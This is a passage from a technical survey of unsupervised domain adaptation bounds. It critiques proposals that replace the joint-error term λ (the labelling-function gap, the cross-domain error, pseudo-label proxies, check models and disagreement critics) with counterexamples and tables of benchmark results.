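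Zhao and colleagues state their theorem for any function class and put no condition on the labelling functions, but their proof requires one. The proof replaces the disagreement between h and f_T in the target with their disagreement in the source plus the divergence. The lemma used for this step applies only when both functions belong to H. In the example, the constant 0 and the correct rule disagree on all six target points and on no source point, and no two thresholds disagree on exactly that set. The version of the bound that averages the gap over source inputs is valid if f_T belongs to H, and the version that averages it over target inputs is valid if f_S does. The older theorem needs no such condition, because total variation covers every set of inputs.

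With the condition added, the theorem is correct but no longer improves on the original, because λ is no larger than the term that replaces it. If f_T belongs to H, it is a candidate for the ideal joint hypothesis. It makes no target errors, and its source error is E_{D_S}|f_S − f_T|, so λ is at most that gap. The same argument with f_S covers the other version.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which their term, the gap between the labelling functions, is supposed to be smaller than λ. It uses the original inputs of their one-dimensional example, where the label is 1 on the upper half of the source interval from −1 to 0 and on the lower half of the target interval from 1 to 2. The gap is 1/2. They state that λ is 1 for the class of classifiers that output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. But the classifier that outputs 0 only between −1 and −1/2 is right on the whole source and half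 the target, and no other member of the class does better, so λ is 1/2, the same as the gap. For classifiers that output 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere, λ is 0 and the gap is still 1/2.

The theorem can also be repaired for rules outside H, by adding the distance from the target's rule to the nearest classifier k in the class:

min_{k ∈ H} ( E_{D_S}|k − f_T| + E_{D_T}|k − f_T| )

When both domains share the same rule, this extra term equals λ. On the alternating points it is 5/6, which brings the bound back to 1.

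Another weakness of the gap is that it depends on values chosen by convention, because a domain determines its labelling function only on inputs that occur there. On the alternating points, one could describe the source by the constant 0 and the target by the constant 1. Both constants belong to H and describe their own domain correctly, but the gap between them is 1 instead of 0. λ does not have this ambiguity, because it uses each labelling function only in its own domain.

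Computing the gap requires labels from both rules on the same inputs. The email provider could ask the new user to label some of the existing users' messages, but a user willing to do that could label their own mail instead, which would test the filter directly.

### The cross-domain error

A more recent version of the same idea comes from Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*. They measure the distance between domains with f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their measure holds h fixed and compares it with every other classifier h′ in H. Let q be the rate at which h and h′ disagree in the target, and p the rate in the source. For classification error, the KL version is the largest value, over all h′, of

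q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If D denotes this value, their bound is ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D) + λ. They remark that λ can be pessimistic, and that replacing it by the cross-domain error is a simple matter:

min{ ε_T(f_S), ε_S(f_T) }

The replacement is the error that each domain's labelling function would make in the other domain. When every input has a definite label, this error equals the gap of Zhao and colleagues, as they point out. Wang and Mao say in their appendix that the replacement works if H contains both labelling functions or functions close enough to them, a condition that Zhao and colleagues do not state.

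The condition matters for their divergence too. Suppose each domain has 1,000 points, alternating with the other domain's, and 1% of each domain's probability is moved to the other domain's points so that the KL divergence is finite. The classifier that labels every point 0 has a source error of 0.01. The largest divergence comes from the threshold that labels only the leftmost point 1, and √(2D) is about 0.08. The domains share one rule, so the cross-domain error is zero and the terms add up to about 0.09, while the actual target error is 0.99.

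Wang and Mao's derivation also needs each input to have one definite label. They define each labelling function as the most likely label of an input. Suppose the two domains have the same inputs and the same most likely labels, but the target's labels differ from these at random 30% of the time. The divergence and the smaller of the two cross-domain errors are then both zero, but a rule that predicts the most likely label makes no source errors and has a target error of 0.3. The original bound still holds because the joint error is also 0.3.

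A learner with unlimited source data and a suitable hypothesis class learns f_S on the source, but it still cannot compute the cross-domain error ε_T(f_S), which depends on the target labels. For a classifier equal to f_S, the version of the bound that uses this error is circular, because it bounds ε_T(f_S) by a divergence plus ε_T(f_S).

### Labels that the network guesses

A different approach fills in the missing target labels. Zhong and colleagues, who had found that λ(g) can rise during training, proposed a method called E-MixNet that tries to hold it down. It uses pseudo-labels, which are the network's own confident predictions on target inputs. Besides the usual feature map, label classifier and measure of divergence, the network has an extra classifier C* that stands in for the ideal joint hypothesis. Each round of training does the following:

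1. Predict labels for a batch of target inputs and keep the confident predictions.
2. Pool these examples with a batch of labelled source examples.
3. Blend each example with one from a class that its label makes least likely. The blend takes 60% of one input and 40% of the other, and mixes the labels in the same proportions.
4. Measure the average squared error of C* on the source examples and on the blended examples, and add the two.
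5. Train the network to reduce this sum together with the source loss and the divergence.

The sum in step 4 is the proxy for the joint error. The blending extends a technique called mixup and makes up for the small number of confident target examples. Including true source labels is meant to dilute wrong guesses. Zhong and colleagues chose squared error because it is bounded and reacts less strongly to incorrect predictions than the usual training loss does.

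On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, E-MixNet averaged 70.6% accuracy over 12 source–target pairs, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On two easier benchmarks, Office-31 and Image-CLEF, the margins over the best earlier method were 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues also added the proxy to four existing adaptation methods. The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home in per cent.

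| Method | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| DANN | 61.3 | 66.8 |
| CDAN | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| SymNets | 67.2 | 68.2 |

Adding the proxy raised accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations of method and task. The gain was smaller in E-MixNet itself. On Image-CLEF, E-MixNet averaged 91.0% with the proxy and 90.1% without it, so even without the proxy it beat the best earlier method, which averaged 89.9%.

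Zhong and colleagues take the accuracy gains as evidence that the proxy curbs the joint error. The gains alone do not establish this, because blending examples is also a general form of data augmentation, which can improve a network for other reasons. Their direct evidence is the graph of the joint error for one Image-CLEF task, mentioned in the previous section.

The proxy cannot detect confident mistakes. Leave the blending aside for a moment, and suppose that the pseudo-labels come from the classifier h. The proxy then looks for a classifier c with a small value of

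ε_S(c∘g) + rate of disagreement between c and the pseudo-labels on the target

Since h is one of the candidates and agrees with all of its own pseudo-labels, the minimum combined error on the source labels and pseudo-labels is never larger than the source error of h, whatever the true target labels are. The joint error is at most this minimum plus the error rate of the pseudo-labels. If h labels every target input, that error rate is ε_T(h∘g), the target error that the bound was supposed to limit.

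The feature map that shifts the target and reverses its labels is an extreme case. A classifier with no source error misclassifies every target input, and nothing in the aligned features makes it less confident about the target than about the source. The proxy is zero, but λ(g) is 1. Blending only averages the wrong labels with others, so it does not correct them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that pseudo-labels may be inaccurate when the domains differ.

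Discarding uncertain predictions can hide the problem. Suppose a network is confident about 700 of 1,000 target images and wrong about 70 of those. An extra classifier that reproduces the network's labels for all 700 shows no errors on them, and the proxy leaves out the other 300 images, where mistakes are probably more common. The proxy therefore does not measure the joint error, although it is a useful training signal.

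### Disagreement with other adapted models

If one network cannot check itself, others might. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* compares the classifier h with a set P of "check models" and leaves the source out of the bound altogether:

ε_T(h) ≤ max_{h′ ∈ P} ε_T(h, h′) + min_{h′ ∈ P} ε_T(h′)

This follows from applying the triangle inequality on the target, with the best check model as the intermediate model. Computing the largest disagreement requires only unlabelled target inputs, and the paper uses it as the estimate of the target error. The other term, the target error of the best check model, replaces λ. It doesn't include source error, but measuring it still requires target labels.

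The check models are DANN-type networks whose source loss plus weighted divergence stays below a set level. The working assumption is that at least one of them does well on the target. To find the check model that disagrees most with h on the target, the method first trains one in the usual way. It then continues training to increase that disagreement, with a penalty if the source loss or the divergence grows. This search may miss the model that disagrees most, which would make the estimate too low.

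A larger set P is more likely to contain a good model, but also a bad one that inflates the estimate. If the networks are flexible enough, P contains both feature maps from the one-dimensional example, one that labels the whole target correctly and one that gets all of it wrong. The estimate for a perfect classifier is then 1. If P contains only the harmful map, a classifier that agrees with it gets an estimate of 0 even though its target error is 1. The paper proves that the estimate differs from the true error by at most the target error of the worst check model, which is also unknown.

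The experiments covered 12 source–target pairs of digit collections and six of object images. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true target error in percentage points. The second method estimates target error as the source error plus a divergence over classifiers with low source error, leaving out λ. The third uses the source error plus the drop in the network's average confidence from source to target.

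| Classifiers evaluated | Check models | Source error + divergence | Source error + drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on the source only | 7.3 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| Objects, trained on the source only | 3.4 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| Digits, adapted | 4.3 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| Objects, adapted | 2.1 | 11.4 | 8.8 |

The divergence tended to overestimate target error even without λ, and confidence underestimated it. The check models' estimates were much closer. The same method can also flag individual inputs on which the check model disagrees with h.

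These are averages of absolute differences, so they do not show how often the estimate was below the true error, which someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know. An estimate that is usually within three points of the true error could still be far too low for the domain where the classifier will be deployed.

### Disagreement with a trained critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, did report how often their estimates were high enough. Theirs is the critic method from the section on the divergence, which trains a second classifier h′ to disagree with ĥ on the target but not on the source. Apart from the sampling term, the bound is

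ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + [ ε_T(ĥ, h′) − ε_S(ĥ, h′) ]

Everything on the right can be estimated without target labels. The assumption is that the true rise in error, ε_T(ĥ) − ε_S(ĥ), is no larger than the bracket. Adding ε_S(ĥ) to both sides gives the bound, so the assumption and the bound are equivalent, as Rosenfeld and Garg themselves point out.

They defend the assumption by appealing to simplicity. Their critics are linear functions of the network's features or of its class scores, the numbers it computes for each class before choosing one. If every such critic that fits the source implies a low target error, they argue, a low error is more likely than a very complicated correct rule. The assumption requires only that some linear critic show at least as large a gap in disagreement as the correct rule, which need not be linear itself.

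The tests used 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs, tissue slides and drawings, and an allowed failure rate δ of 1%. The table separates networks trained against a domain classifier, as in DANN, from those trained in other ways. "Held" is the share of cases in which the true target error did not exceed the estimate, and "gap" is the average absolute difference between the two in percentage points.

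| Estimate | Held, other training | Gap | Held, adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |

The confidence-based estimates are often close but usually too optimistic. With the critic on class scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases without adversarial training and was 15 points from the true error on average. Part of the gap comes from small samples. Some target sets had only 68 images, and for those the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

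Dropping the sampling term halves the gap, but a quarter of the bounds then no longer hold. Restricting the critic has a similar effect. As Rosenfeld and Garg gave it fewer directions of variation in the features, the estimates fell and eventually became too low. The critic also took longer to agree with ĥ on the source. Slow agreement can therefore serve as a rough warning that the estimates are too low, and checking it requires no target labels.

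Adversarial training weakens the bound for a reason they predicted. If a critic's disagreement with ĥ rises by Δ from source to target, labeling an input "target" whenever the two disagree gives a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training has aligned the features so well that no such domain classifier exceeds 55% accuracy, Δ is at most 0.10, and the estimate is at most 10 points above the source error, however bad ĥ is on the target. With the map that shifts the target and reverses its labels, Δ is zero for every critic and the target error is 1. The critic is least reliable where alignment has moved the missing information into λ(g).

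Anyone who later obtains target labels can check the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg derive a stricter inequality that, when it holds, confirms the assumption with a small chosen probability of error, which they set at one in a million. With 5,000 inputs from each domain, the inequality requires the measured target error to be at least 10.5 points below the estimate without its sampling term. Among the non-adversarial cases with at least 500 target inputs, this test confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases with all features and 25.7% with class scores. In the remaining cases, the assumption may be true or false.

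They also tried to make the older estimates more cautious. For each dataset, they used the labels of all the other datasets to find how much to add to an estimate so that it would hold in 95% of cases. Thresholded confidence then held in 94.4% of cases, and its average gap was 15 points, the same as the critic's. But when it failed, it underestimated the error by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

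### Whether anything removes the unknown

The table applies each proposal to the classifier that always outputs 0 on the twelve alternating points. The last column gives the limit that a learner would calculate under that proposal's assumption. For the check models, P consists of the thresholds that make no source errors.

| Quantity in place of λ | Assumption | Data needed for the quantity | Limit on the alternating points |
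|---|---|---|---|
| None, λ kept and set to zero | one classifier in H is right in both domains | labels from both domains | 1/6 |
| Gap between labelling functions, or cross-domain error | the rules agree and belong to H | both domains' labels for the same inputs | 1/6 |
| Proxy from pseudo-labels | confident predictions are right | labelled source, unlabelled target | 1/6 |
| Target error of the best check model | one check model is right on the target | labelled target | 1/6 |
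| Critic's difference in disagreement | the error rises by no more than this difference | unlabelled source and target | 1/6 |

The learner's data are the same under both labellings of the target points, so an upper bound that holds for both has to be 1. Each proposal gets below 1 only by assuming that the unfavourable labelling does not occur, which the learner cannot check from these data.

The 2025 and 2026 proposals in earlier sections follow the same pattern. Mishra and Liu add a second assumption to the critic's, Stavropoulos keeps λ as a separate term, and *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* requires the learner to supply a prior.

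A restated assumption can still be easier to judge or test. The gap between the labelling functions isolates conflict between the domains, the part of λ that a domain expert can assess. The critic's assumption concerns one trained classifier instead of the best one in a class, so the email provider could test it on past users, as suggested earlier for λ, without searching for an ideal joint hypothesis. Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments amount to such a test for image benchmarks. The drop from 98.9% to 75.0% under adversarial training is a reason to repeat the test whenever the training method changes.
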